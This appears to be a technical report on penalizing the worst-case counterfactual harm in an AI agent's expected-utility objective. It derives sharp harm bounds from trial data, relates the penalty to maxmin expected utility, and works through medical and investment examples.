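# Worst-Case Harm Penalties in Expected-Utility Objectives for AI Agents

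## The harm-penalized objective and why its harm term has no single value

A worst-case harm penalty is a term in an AI agent's objective that marks an action down by the most harm it could be doing, given the experimental evidence. Like a conventional agent, an agent with this penalty pursues good average results, but it will sacrifice some of that average to avoid leaving particular people worse off than they would have been without it. In the standard medical example, a patient killed by a drug and a patient killed by the disease count the same in the mortality figures, yet most doctors would regard the two deaths differently. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) turned this distinction into a formula that an agent can optimize. Applying the formula requires knowing what would have happened to each patient under a different action, which ordinary experiments do not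 reveal, however large they are. Penalizing the worst case is one way to handle this missing information.

### Expected utility, causal models and the default action

An agent that maximizes expected utility gives each outcome a number, its utility. It weighs the numbers by how probable each outcome y is under an action a, and takes the action with the highest total:

E[U | a] = Σ P(y | a) × U(a, y), summing over outcomes y.

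If survival counts 1 and death counts 0, a treatment that 80% of patients survive has an expected utility of 0.8, and the agent prefers it to a treatment that 70% survive. The utilities are those of the person affected, not the agent's. The expected utility doesn't depend on which patients make up the 80%.

Questions about particular patients require a structural causal model, in which each variable is a fixed function of its causes and a random background term. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (Park and Lee, 2026) gives the example of a clinic with two treatments, 0 and 1. The background term u is the patient's age, rescaled to be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to patients with u of 0.8 or more and treatment 1 to everyone else. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if u is below 0.4. Under treatment 1, the threshold is lower by a fixed amount, say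 0.1, so a patient recovers only if u is below 0.3.

In the clinic's records, nobody on treatment 0 recovered, because all of those patients were old, while 37.5% of those on treatment 1 did. Suppose a researcher instead assigns the treatments at random. In the model, this means replacing the physicians' rule with a constant and keeping the recovery function the same. Treatment 0 then cures 40% and treatment 1 cures 30%, so the ranking reverses. The distribution of outcomes when somebody imposes an action in this way is the action's interventional distribution, and an ideal randomized trial measures it.

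The model also gives each patient's outcome under both treatments, which the trial does not show. A patient with u = 0.35 recovers under treatment 0 but not under treatment 1. These are the patient's potential outcomes, written Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, and the patient has both whichever treatment the physician chooses. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) describes the usual hierarchy for sorting causal questions, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels: seeing (what the records contain), doing (what happens if one acts) and imagining (what would have happened had one acted otherwise). Harm, as Richens and colleagues define it, belongs to the third level.

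Richens and colleagues start from the counterfactual comparative account in moral philosophy, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. "Had nobody performed it" is vague, so they compare the action with a default action, written ā, which the user of the formula must specify. The natural default is a placebo or no treatment when judging a new drug, and standard care when judging a negligent doctor. The default has zero harm because any action has zero harm compared with itself, but that doesn't make it the right thing to do. In the clinic example, with treatment 0 as the default, treatment 1 harms the patients with u between 0.3 and 0.4, who are one in ten.

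### Harm, benefit and the exchange rate between them

Suppose the agent took action a and outcome y followed. In a causal model M, the harm is the average amount by which utility under the default would have exceeded the utility the person got, counting only the cases where it would have:

h(a, y; M) = Σ P(Y(ā) = y′ | a, y; M) × max{0, U(ā, y′) − U(a, y)}, summing over y′.

The benefit b(a, y; M) has the same form with the two utilities exchanged, so it counts only the cases where the person did better than she would have under the default. Averaging over the outcomes of a gives expected harm and expected benefit, which an agent can compute before it acts. (Richens and colleagues also condition everything on a context x, such as the patient's medical history. It changes nothing in what follows, so the formulas here omit it.)

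Their first theorem ties these two quantities to expected utility:

E[U | a] − E[U | ā] = E[b | a; M] − E[h | a; M].

The proof is short. Write z for the difference U(a, y) − U(ā, y′) in one case. Benefit counts max{0, z}, harm counts max{0, −z}, and the first minus the second is always z, whatever the sign of z. Expected benefit minus expected harm is therefore

Σ P(Y(a) = y, Y(ā) = y′; M) × [U(a, y) − U(ā, y′)], summing over y and y′.

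Each term in the bracket involves only one of the two potential outcomes. Summing over y′ in the U(a, y) term leaves the ordinary distribution of outcomes under a, and summing over y in the U(ā, y′) term leaves the ordinary distribution under ā, so the sum reduces to E[U | a] − E[U | ā]. This result requires that no hidden factor influences both the agent's choice and the outcome, as when the agent assigns actions at random.

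It follows that a plain expected-utility maximizer is indifferent to harm in a precise sense. If one action has K more expected benefit than another and also K more expected harm, their expected utilities are equal and the agent has no reason to prefer either. To change this, Richens and colleagues subtract a further penalty, with a harm weight λ:

E[U | a] − λ × E[h | a; M].

This is the harm-penalized objective. Substituting the theorem turns it into

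E[U | ā] + E[b | a; M] − (1 + λ) × E[h | a; M].

The term E[U | ā] is the same for every action, so it does not affect the choice. If an action adds K units of expected harm, it must also add (1 + λ)K units of expected benefit to keep the objective's value unchanged. With survival as the utility, an action must save two people for each person it kills when λ = 1, and ten when λ = 9. Expected utility already subtracts each unit of harm once, and λ sets the additional penalty. At λ = 0, one unit of benefit offsets one unit of harm. A negative λ would make the agent seek out harm, so λ is at least zero from here on.

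### Two treatments with the same survival rate

Half of the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in total. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction, so survival is again 80%. An agent that maximizes survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. Richens and colleagues expect doctors to favour treatment 1, because nobody who dies after receiving it would have lived without it.

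Their structural model gives each patient three hidden traits, independent of one another. Half of the patients are robust, meaning that they recover without treatment. Two in five are resistant to treatment 1. One in five is allergic to treatment 2. An untreated patient survives if robust. A patient on treatment 1 survives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 survives if not allergic. Multiplying the probabilities of the traits gives the whole population:

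| Robust | Resistant to 1 | Allergic to 2 | Share of patients | Untreated | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 4% | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | yes | no | 16% | lives | lives | lives |
| yes | no | yes | 6% | lives | lives | dies |
| yes | no | no | 24% | lives | lives | lives |
| no | yes | yes | 4% | dies | dies | dies |
| no | yes | no | 16% | dies | dies | lives |
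| no | no | yes | 6% | dies | lives | dies |
| no | no | no | 24% | dies | lives | lives |

With no treatment as the default and survival as the utility, expected harm is the share of patients who die under the treatment but would have lived without it. This share is zero for treatment 1. For treatment 2 it is 10%, made up of the robust patients (4%) and the allergic patients (6%). Another 10% die under treatment 2 but would have died without it too. Expected benefit is 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, which equals their gain in survival over no treatment, as the theorem requires. The harm-penalized objective is 0.8 for treatment 1 and 0.8 − 0.1λ for treatment 2, so the agent chooses treatment 1 for any positive λ.

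### Why trials cannot settle the amount of harm

The analysis so far took the model as given. Suppose instead that the agent has only perfect trial results: 50% survive untreated, 80% survive with treatment 1, and 80% survive with treatment 2. The variations below, derived here from the example's numbers, show how little these figures determine.

Suppose the mechanisms were swapped, so that treatment 1 cured everybody except the allergic and treatment 2 failed only in resistant patients who are not robust. The survival rates in the trials would still be 50%, 80% and 80%, but treatment 1 would now kill 10% of patients, all of whom would have lived without it, and treatment 2 would harm nobody. Survival rates from trials therefore cannot even identify which treatment is harmful.

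Nor can they show how dangerous it is. Return to the original mechanisms, and cross-classify the patients by what happens to them untreated and what happens to them on treatment 2. Then shift a share φ of the population between the cells:

| | Lives with treatment 2 | Dies with treatment 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives untreated | 0.4 − φ | 0.1 + φ | 0.5 |
| Dies untreated | 0.4 + φ | 0.1 − φ | 0.5 |
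| Total | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

The trials measure the totals, and φ cancels out of every one. Harm is the upper right cell, 0.1 + φ. At φ = 0 the table reproduces the original model, in which allergy and robustness are independent. At φ = −0.1 the allergy affects only patients whom the disease would have killed, so treatment 2 harms nobody. At φ = 0.1 it affects only robust patients, and the harm is 0.2. Benefit rises by the same amount as harm, from 0.3 to 0.5, so benefit minus harm stays at 0.3.

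Whether the agent prefers treatment 2 to no treatment depends on φ, which does not appear in any trial. With λ = 2, treatment 2 scores 0.8 when φ is −0.1, 0.6 when φ is 0, and 0.4 when φ is 0.1. Leaving the patient untreated scores 0.5.

Each version of the table corresponds to a legitimate structural causal model. The model's background term is the patient's full list of potential outcomes, drawn with the probabilities in the table, and its function reads off the entry for the chosen action. Richens and colleagues use the same construction in their proofs, along with a shift like φ, to show that the problem extends well beyond this example. When neither action has a certain outcome and the utilities of the two actions overlap, models that agree on every interventional distribution can disagree on harm. *Causal Inference Through the Structural Causal Marginal Problem* (2022) also explains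 that a single number can index the whole family of models when the cause and effect each have two values.

Models that reproduce the same interventional distributions are called compatible models. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) associates interventions with marginal distributions, the totals in the table, and counterfactuals with the joint distribution inside it. A coupling is a joint distribution of the outcomes under two actions that keeps each action's own distribution fixed, and each value of φ gives a different coupling of the same two trials. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) defines a quantity as identified from experiments if it can be computed uniquely from the set of all interventional distributions. Expected utility is identified in this sense, but expected harm in general is not.

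A bigger trial would not narrow the range of possible harm. A trial with a million patients would reduce the error on the 50% and the 80%, but φ affects neither figure. The range stays wide because each patient supplies only one entry from the list of potential outcomes. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Realizability*, assume that in the physical world a unit, such as a patient, can go through a given causal mechanism at most once. A patient who dies cannot be treated again. They argue that giving a patient an antidote and starting again does not get round the limit either, because the patient may have changed in the meantime, for instance by developing a tolerance to the drug, so the second attempt is in effect a trial on a new patient.

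The same paper explains that some counterfactual data can be collected, contrary to common belief. An experimenter can sometimes record which treatment a patient would have chosen and then assign one at random, which yields the joint distribution of natural choice and outcome. These data are counterfactual, but they still contain only one outcome per patient. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, later established which counterfactual quantities can be identified from physically obtainable data and derived bounds for some of those that cannot.

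So the trial alone cannot establish the exact amount of harm. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017), following the statistician Philip Dawid, calls statements about the joint behaviour of background noise under different interventions "in principle unfalsifiable and untestable". *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) treats the probability that a person fares well under one action and badly under the other as something that may be assumed, since no trial can measure it. Setting this probability to zero is the "no harm" assumption, also known as monotonicity. An agent that makes this assumption without good grounds sets its harm penalty to zero even though its actions may cause harm.

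### Penalizing the largest harm the experiments allow

In an appendix on the limits of their method, Richens and colleagues propose a remedy for the case where nobody knows the causal model: put an upper bound on harm in place of harm itself. The bound depends only on interventional distributions, so trials can supply it. Write H⁺(a) for the upper harm bound, the largest expected harm of action a across all compatible models. The worst-case objective is then

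W(a) = E[U | a] − λ × H⁺(a).

As written, this is a pessimistic penalty attached to an ordinary expectation. It is also the worst case of the objective as a whole. In every compatible model E[U | a] has the same value, because it depends only on the interventional distribution of a. Taking the minimum over compatible models M therefore leaves that term alone, and since λ is not negative, the minimum falls where harm is largest:

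min over M of { E[U | a] − λ × E[h | a; M] } = E[U | a] − λ × max over M of E[h | a; M] = W(a).

An agent that maximizes W(a) is choosing the action whose harm-penalized objective is highest in the compatible model least favourable to that action.

Economists call this rule maxmin expected utility. In *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (working paper 1986, journal article 1989), Gilboa and Schmeidler motivate it with an experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Urn A holds 50 black and 50 red balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, black and red in unknown proportion. Within each urn, people are indifferent between betting on black and betting on red, but they prefer either bet on urn A to either bet on urn B. No single probability of drawing black from urn B can explain this, because it would have to be below one half to make betting on black worse than in urn A, and above one half to make betting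 on red worse. Gilboa and Schmeidler adopt the explanation that people consider a set of probabilities and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set.

Their theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions for an agent to rank options by their minimum expected utility over some closed and convex set of probability distributions. Some of the conditions are the usual consistency requirements. The two distinctive ones are certainty-independence (mixing each of two options with the same constant payoff, in the same proportion, does not change their ranking) and uncertainty aversion (if the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one).

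The harm problem fits this form under a mapping derived in this report. Let the state of nature be the patient's full list of potential outcomes, so that each compatible model gives a probability distribution over states. With finitely many outcomes, these distributions form a closed and convex set, because the trials fix only certain sums of the state probabilities. In a given state, action a has value U(a, Y(a)) − λ × max{0, U(ā, Y(ā)) − U(a, Y(a))}. The expected value is the harm-penalized objective, and the lowest expected value over the set is W(a). In the original theorem, the set expresses the agent's own attitude to uncertainty, but Gilboa and Schmeidler also allow it to be the set of possible distributions in a statistical problem, which links their result to Abraham Wald's older minimax criterion. The second interpretation fits here because the trials determine the set.

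The harm problem differs from the urns because its payoff includes an outcome that never occurs. Anybody can tip out urn B and count the balls, but the agent could not confirm the loss it is guarding against, even afterwards.

The two-treatment example shows a drawback of this caution. The treatments have identical survival figures, so the upper harm bound based on those figures alone is 0.2 for both, and both score 0.8 − 0.2λ. The worst-case agent is therefore indifferent between them, as is an agent that only maximizes survival, whereas the agent that knew the causal model chose treatment 1 at any positive λ.

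## Computing the largest harm the experiments allow

Simple arithmetic on two survival rates gives the upper harm bound of 0.2 that the two treatments share. When outcomes can take more than two values, the calculation requires an integral. In both cases, the bound is the harm under the most harmful coupling of the two trial arms.

### Two outcomes

Suppose a share p0 of patients survive under the default and a share p1 survive under the action. With survival as the utility, expected harm is the share h who would live under the default and die under the action. Given h, the trial totals determine the other three cells:

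| | Lives under the action | Dies under the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives under the default | p0 − h | h | p0 |
| Dies under the default | p1 − p0 + h | 1 − p1 − h | 1 − p0 |
| Total | p1 | 1 − p1 | 1 |

No cell can be negative. The upper left cell therefore requires h ≤ p0, the lower right cell h ≤ 1 − p1, and the lower left cell h ≥ p0 − p1. Since h is itself a cell, it is at least zero. Together,

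max(0, p0 − p1) ≤ h ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1).

Every h in this range fills the table with valid probabilities, so each belongs to a compatible model. The interval is therefore sharp: the trials alone cannot justify a narrower one. Its ends are the Fréchet bounds. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), derived them for causal questions by linear programming, minimizing and maximizing over all joint distributions that fit the experimental data. Their formula gives bounds on the probability that a person does well with a treatment and badly without it, which is the benefit in the survival example. Swapping the two actions gives the formula for harm.

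For either treatment in the running example, p0 is 0.5 and p1 is 0.8, so harm lies between 0 and 0.2. The two ends are the cases φ = −0.1 and φ = 0.1 of the earlier table:

| | Lower end: lives treated | Lower end: dies treated | Upper end: lives treated | Upper end: dies treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives untreated | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Dies untreated | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |

If the action lowers survival, the lower end rises above zero. When 80% of patients survive under the default and 50% under the action, at least 30% would survive under the default but die under the action, and the harm could be as high as 0.5. Harm is also possible when the averages are equal. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, gives the example of a website test in which half of the users click with each version. The new version might affect nobody, or it might lead one half of the users to start clicking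 and the other half to stop.

### Any number of outcomes

Harm depends on outcomes only through their utilities, so the calculation needs only two one-dimensional distributions, even when the outcome is as complicated as a brain scan or a full medical record. Let V0 be a person's utility under the default and Va their utility under the action. Their cumulative distribution functions, F0(t) and Fa(t), are the probabilities that V0 and Va, respectively, are at most t. An ideal trial measures both functions.

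Consider one person. If V0 is larger than Va, the harm to her is the distance between them. That distance is the total length of all the thresholds t that she exceeds under the default but not under the action. Averaging over people gives

E[h | a; M] = ∫ P(Va ≤ t < V0; M) dt.

At each threshold this is a two-outcome problem, with "utility above t" in the place of survival. The "survival rate" is 1 − F0(t) under the default and 1 − Fa(t) under the action, so the Fréchet bounds become

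max(0, Fa(t) − F0(t)) ≤ P(Va ≤ t < V0; M) ≤ min(Fa(t), 1 − F0(t)).

Integrating over t bounds the harm:

H⁺(a) = ∫ min(Fa(t), 1 − F0(t)) dt,

H⁻(a) = ∫ max(0, Fa(t) − F0(t)) dt.

These bounds cannot be tightened, because one model reaches the upper limit at every threshold t and another reaches the lower limit at every t. In both models, each person has a rank r, spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and her default utility is the r-quantile of F0. A person with r = 0.9 does better under the default than about 90% of people. For the upper bound, her utility under the action is the (1 − r)-quantile of Fa, so the people who would do best under the default do worst under the action. She is above t under the default if r > F0(t), and at or below t under the action if r ≥ 1 − Fa(t). Both hold for a share min(Fa(t), 1 − F0(t)) of ranks, which is the upper limit. For the lower bound, her utility under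 the action is the r-quantile of Fa. Both conditions then hold when F0(t) < r ≤ Fa(t), which is a share max(0, Fa(t) − F0(t)) of ranks, the lower limit.

The derivation is given here in full because the sources state the result for neighbouring quantities. *Moments of Causal Effects* (2025) bounds the same threshold probability. *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023) proves the lower formula by a different method, for the expected positive part of a treatment's effect, which is the benefit. The most general statement is a theorem of Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*. It covers every bounded function of the two potential outcomes that is submodular. For harm, this condition means the following. Take two people, one of whom would do better than the other under the default,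 and two utilities to hand out under the action. Giving the lower one to the person with more to lose never makes total harm smaller than giving it to the other. Repeated swaps of this kind lead to fully reversed ranks, where harm is largest, and the opposite swaps lead to equal ranks, where it is smallest. (The threshold argument does not need bounded utilities, only finite averages.)

To illustrate the formulas, suppose utility is measured in remaining years of life. Under the default, equal fifths of patients live 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 more years. Under the action, equal fifths live 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 more years, so the action adds one year on average.

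| Threshold t | Fa(t) | F0(t) | min(Fa, 1 − F0) | max(0, Fa − F0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 3 to 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 to 5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 5 to 6 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Integral | | | 1.4 | 0.2 |

The pairings give the same answers. Pairing in reversed rank order matches 6 years under the default with 1 under the action, 5 with 3, 4 with 5, 3 with 7 and 2 with 9. Two groups lose, one by five years and the other by two, so the average loss is 7/5, or 1.4 years. With equal ranks, only the bottom group loses, by one year, and the average loss is 0.2 years. Any value in between is possible, since a model can apply one pairing to some of the population and the other to the rest.

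The same method works on trial records. For arms of equal size, the calculation sorts one arm's outcomes in ascending order and the other's in descending order, pairs them line by line, and averages the losses, counting gains as zero. Kawakami and Tian give a version for unequal arms and tied values, and report that it runs much faster than searching for the extreme coupling by numerical optimization. Sampling error has to be handled separately.

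Kawakami and Tian describe cases where reversed ranks are plausible, such as a remedial class that mostly helps the weakest pupils. Equal ranks are plausible when two actions differ only in strength, like two doses of one drug. Kawakami and Tian add that researchers generally can't test either assumption with trial data.

The penalty is on the amount of harm, so a designer who wants to penalize the number of people harmed needs a different calculation. In the example, reversed ranks leave two patients in five worse off, with a total harm of 1.4. Matching 6 with 5, 4 with 3 and 2 with 1 leaves three in five worse off but lowers total harm to 0.6. Kallus gives a sharp formula for the largest share of people a treatment could harm, which here yields 0.6. *Individual Treatment Effect* (2025) adds that sharp bounds on the distribution of individual effects generally lie at neither extreme pairing,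 except when there are only two outcomes.

A designer who wants to weight large losses more heavily can square the loss. *Probability of worthwhile effect of monotone-response treatments* (2026) draws on a standard result that pairing outcomes of equal rank minimizes the average of any convex function of their difference. The squared loss is such a function, and it is also submodular, so pairing outcomes in reverse rank order still maximizes its average.

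### One model that is worst for every action

The worst-case objective takes the largest harm separately for each action. In principle it could therefore judge each action by a different causal model, and so describe no possible world as a whole. The rank construction rules this out. Give each person one rank r, assign her the r-quantile of the default's utilities, and assign her the (1 − r)-quantile for every other action. If several outcomes share a utility, an independent random draw selects among them in the right proportions. The resulting structural causal model, M*, reproduces the interventional distribution of every action, so it is compatible with the trials. It also reverses every action's ranks against the default, so E[h | a; M*] = H⁺(a) for all actions together. Hence

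W(a) = E[U | a] − λ × E[h | a; M*].

The worst-case objective is thus the ordinary harm-penalized objective in one particular model, so an agent that can already optimize the ordinary objective needs no new methods to optimize the worst-case one.

In the two-treatment example, patients in the top half of the ranking survive untreated under the model M*. Both treatments kill the same people, the top fifth of the ranking, and save everyone else.

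The construction works because we measure the harm of every action against the same default. Without a common baseline, it can fail. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) study changes to a policy already in use, under which different patients may be on different treatments, and limit the worst-case harm of the change as a whole. Suppose that a third of patients are on each of treatments A, B and C, assigned at random, and that half survive on each. A reform moves the first group from A to B, the second from B to C and the third from C to A. Any one move could harm half of the patients it affects. But if B saves exactly the patients whom A does not, and C saves exactly those whom B does not, then A and C save the same people and the third move harms nobody. No patient could be harmed by more than one of the three moves, so the largest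 average harm is one third. Averaging the separate bounds would give one half.

Unmeasured factors that affect who gets which treatment can cause a similar difficulty. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) bounds the average outcome of each of several treatments in that setting, but does not establish whether a single distribution can attain all the bounds at once. This question does not arise when the trials are ideal and there is a single default.

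A further consequence concerns randomizing. Cautious agents often gain by tossing a coin. Someone who must bet on the colour of a ball from Ellsberg's second urn, where the mix of black and red is unknown, can let a coin choose the colour and so secure an even chance of winning whatever the urn holds. A worst-case harm penalty offers no such gain. Suppose the agent takes action a with probability q(a), without regard to patients' hidden traits, and that harm counts the loss from whichever action it ends up taking. In any model, the value of this lottery is the average of the actions' values, weighted by q(a). Every term in the average is lowest in the same model, M*, so the worst case of the lottery is the average of the worst cases:

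W(q) = Σ q(a) × W(a), summing over actions a.

An average cannot exceed its largest term, so some single action always does at least as well as the lottery.

### Normally distributed utilities

When both utilities are normal, the bounds have a closed form. Let the default's utility have mean m0 and standard deviation s0, let the action's have mean ma and standard deviation sa, and write D for the mean gain, ma − m0. A person's rank corresponds to a standard normal value Z, and her default utility is m0 + s0·Z. Reversed ranks make her utility under the action ma − sa·Z, so she gains D − (s0 + sa)·Z. Equal ranks make it ma + sa·Z, and she gains D + (sa − s0)·Z. The gain is normal with mean D in both cases, and only its standard deviation s differs:

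- upper bound: s = s0 + sa
- lower bound: s = |sa − s0|

Harm is the average loss, counting gains as zero. Since the gain has the same distribution as D + s·Z, a loss occurs when Z is below −D/s:

harm = ∫ (−D − s·z) φ(z) dz over z < −D/s = s·φ(D/s) − D·Φ(−D/s).

φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. In the earlier table, φ was the shift. If s is zero, harm is max(0, −D).

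Models in which the two utilities are jointly normal with some correlation ρ lie between the two ends, and have s² = s0² + sa² − 2ρ·s0·sa. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* recommends building counterfactual models similarly, by first choosing a dependence between normal variables and then mapping them onto the distributions that the experiments fix. As ρ falls from 1 to −1, s increases, and harm rises steadily because its derivative with respect to s, φ(D/s), is positive.

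An example from Richens and colleagues shows how far apart the ends can be. Alice has invested $80 and expects a normally distributed return with a mean of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and return her $80. The default is to leave it alone. The formula gives these bounds on expected harm:

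| Action | Mean gain D | Lower harm bound | Upper harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $10 | $10 | $0 | $75 |
| Multiply by 20 | $1,900 | $158 | $209 |
| Cancel | −$20 | $51 | $51 |

In the story, the trade can't harm Alice, because it adds $10 to the return she would have had anyway. An agent that had only the two distributions of returns could not know this. Given only those distributions, the trade might pay well exactly when her own investment would have paid badly, and badly when it would have paid well, with an average loss of $75. The upper bound on the trade's harm is higher than the bound for cancelling, even though cancelling lowers her expected return.

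### The published normal formula gives the lower end

Richens and colleagues have their own formula for normal outcomes, their Theorem 5. It assumes that utility equals a mean plus a noise term times a standard deviation, where the mean and the standard deviation may depend on the action but the noise term is the same for all actions. In the notation used here, their result is

|sa − s0|·φ(D/|sa − s0|) − D·Φ(−D/|sa − s0|).

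This is the lower harm bound, which they write with the error function, a rescaled version of Φ. A shared noise term keeps everybody's rank the same under every action, and this gives the least harm of all the models compatible with the experiments. The assumption is right for Alice's investment, because the same market movements affect her return whichever action is taken. For a drug, it is a claim about biology that could be wrong, and a randomized trial cannot check it.

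The claim matters for the paper's main illustration, a dose-response model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole fitted to trial data. The model has three independent random terms. One grows with the dose, one grows with a curved function of the dose, and one is unrelated to the dose. To apply Theorem 5, Richens and colleagues rewrite it as a model with a single noise term. This preserves the distribution of outcomes at every dose, so both versions fit the trials equally well, but it changes the harm. Let A be the combined variance of the first two terms, which vanish at zero dose, and V the variance of the third. If the terms stay separate, the third cancels when a patient's outcomes on and off the drug are compared, and the gain has a standard deviation of √A. If they are merged, the standard deviation is √(V + A) − √V, which is smaller, and so the harm is smaller too. The harm figures in the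 illustration are therefore the smallest that the fitted outcome distributions allow, and an agent that relied on them would be making the most optimistic assumption possible.

### Harm after the outcome is known

The bounds so far apply before the agent acts. Afterwards one may want to know how much of a bad outcome to attribute to the action. If a patient has died on the treatment, the harm is the probability that she would have lived without it, which is the joint probability from the first table divided by the probability of what happened:

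P(Y(0) = 1 | Y(1) = 0) ≤ min(p0, 1 − p1) / (1 − p1) = min(1, p0 / (1 − p1)).

Tian and Pearl likewise divide by the probability of the observed outcome. Richens and colleagues propose the upper bound in an appendix, where they first state the joint bound correctly but then invert the ratio in the conditional formula, writing (1 − p1) / p0 instead of p0 / (1 − p1).

Because of this slip, the printed version can give wrong bounds. For treatment 2, the correct bound is min(1, 0.5/0.2) = 1, so the drug might have caused every death among patients who took it. Multiplying by the 20% who die gives the upper harm bound of 0.2. The printed ratio gives 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and an expected harm of 0.08. This is below the harm of 0.1 in the original model, so the printed expression is not an upper bound. In other cases it is too high. If 10% survive under the default and 40% die under the action, the correct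 conditional bound is 0.25 and the printed one is 1.

Even with the ratio corrected, the formula can be looser than necessary, because it bounds the probability of each possible default outcome separately before adding up the harms, and the separate bounds can sum to more than 1. Suppose treatment 2 also has side effects that cause a loss of 0.1 whether or not the patient survives. A patient who dies on it loses 1.1 if she would otherwise have lived and 0.1 if she would have died anyway. The corrected formula allows an average loss of 1.2, which is more than any patient could suffer. The integral formula avoids this because it uses a single coupling.

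### When the trials determine the harm exactly

Subtracting the lower end from the upper gives the bound width. For two outcomes it is the smallest of four numbers:

width = min(p0, 1 − p0, p1, 1 − p1).

Liang and Wu (2025), in *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning*, state the same result in terms of the information in a pair of bounds, which they define as 1 minus the width and show to be equal to the largest of the same four numbers. In the running example, the smallest of the four is 0.2, the death rate on treatment. The width is never more than 0.5, which it reaches in the website example, where the click rate is one half for both versions.

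The width is zero only if one of the survival rates is 0 or 1, which makes one of the two outcomes certain. For example, if everybody dies untreated, no treatment can make anyone worse off by this measure, and if everybody survives untreated, every death on the treatment is harm. Kallus proved that data can identify the share of people harmed only when at least one of the two outcomes does not vary. His theorem applies within each group of people who share the same measured characteristics, and dividing people into such groups can narrow the bound.

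For general utilities, applying the two-outcome width at each threshold gives

H⁺(a) − H⁻(a) = ∫ min(F0(t), 1 − F0(t), Fa(t), 1 − Fa(t)) dt.

The integrand is positive only where both utilities could fall on either side of t. The width is therefore zero if one utility is certain, as when the assistant cancels Alice's investment. It is also zero if the two ranges of utility do not overlap, because the worst result of one action is at least as good as the best result of the other, so every coupling gives the same harm. Otherwise the width is positive, though it may be small. If only 1% of patients die on a treatment, the two-outcome width is at most 0.01, regardless of how many die without it.

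## How the harm weight and the bound width decide what the agent does

An agent that maximizes the worst-case objective departs from the default only if an action's average improvement is large enough relative to the most harm it could be causing. The required improvement depends on the harm weight and on how much uncertainty about the harm remains after the experiments. This rule produces some surprising behaviour, including a preference for bold actions over modest ones.

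### The break-even harm weight

The default has zero harm in every causal model, as Richens and colleagues prove, so its worst-case value is just its expected utility. Write D for an action's gain, E[U | a] − E[U | ā]. The action does at least as well as the default when E[U | a] − λ × H⁺(a) ≥ E[U | ā], which rearranges to

D ≥ λ × H⁺(a).

Dividing by the upper harm bound gives the break-even harm weight:

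λ* = D / H⁺(a).

The agent prefers the action when the harm weight λ is below λ* and keeps the default when λ is above λ*. If the action lowers expected utility, the agent rejects it at every λ. If the action raises expected utility and the upper harm bound is zero, the agent prefers it at every λ.

We can also interpret λ* through the ratio of the action's expected benefit to its expected harm in the worst compatible model, which is 1 + λ*. Expected benefit minus expected harm equals D in every model, so the expected benefit in the worst one is D + H⁺(a). Dividing this by the expected harm, H⁺(a), gives 1 + λ*.

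In the running medical example, both treatments raise survival from 50% to 80%:

| | Gain | Harm in the true model | λ* if the model is known | Upper harm bound | λ* in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | no limit | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

At a harm weight of λ = 2, an agent that knows the true model gives treatment 1, and 80% of patients survive. A worst-case agent with the same weight treats nobody, to avoid risking a harm that treatment 1 never causes, and 50% survive.

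When the agent has more than two options, each action's worst-case value can be plotted as a straight line against λ. The line starts at the action's expected utility and falls at a rate equal to its upper harm bound, while the default's line is flat. The agent picks the action whose line is highest at the agent's λ. As λ rises, it switches to actions with smaller upper harm bounds, because their lines fall more slowly. The last action it chooses before switching to the default is the one with the highest λ*. An action can beat the default over some range of λ and still never be chosen, because another action's line is higher throughout that range.

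### The harm weight is also the price of not knowing

The upper harm bound equals the lower bound plus the bound width. Substituting this into the rule and moving one term across gives

D − λ × H⁻(a) ≥ λ × (H⁺(a) − H⁻(a)).

The left side is the action's advantage over the default in the least harmful compatible model. The right side is λ times the bound width. A designer might raise λ for a moral reason, such as the view that a death caused by a drug is much worse than a death from disease. This also makes the agent more reluctant to act on incomplete evidence, whether or not the designer intends it, because the worst-case objective has no separate setting for that reluctance.

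If the lower bound is zero, the rule reduces to D ≥ λ × width, so λ and the width affect the decision only through their product. For the same D, an agent with λ = 2 and a width of 0.2 makes the same decision as an agent with λ = 4 and a width of 0.1. Halving the width doubles λ*, so evidence that treatment 2 harms at most 10% of patients would raise its λ* from 1.5 to 3.

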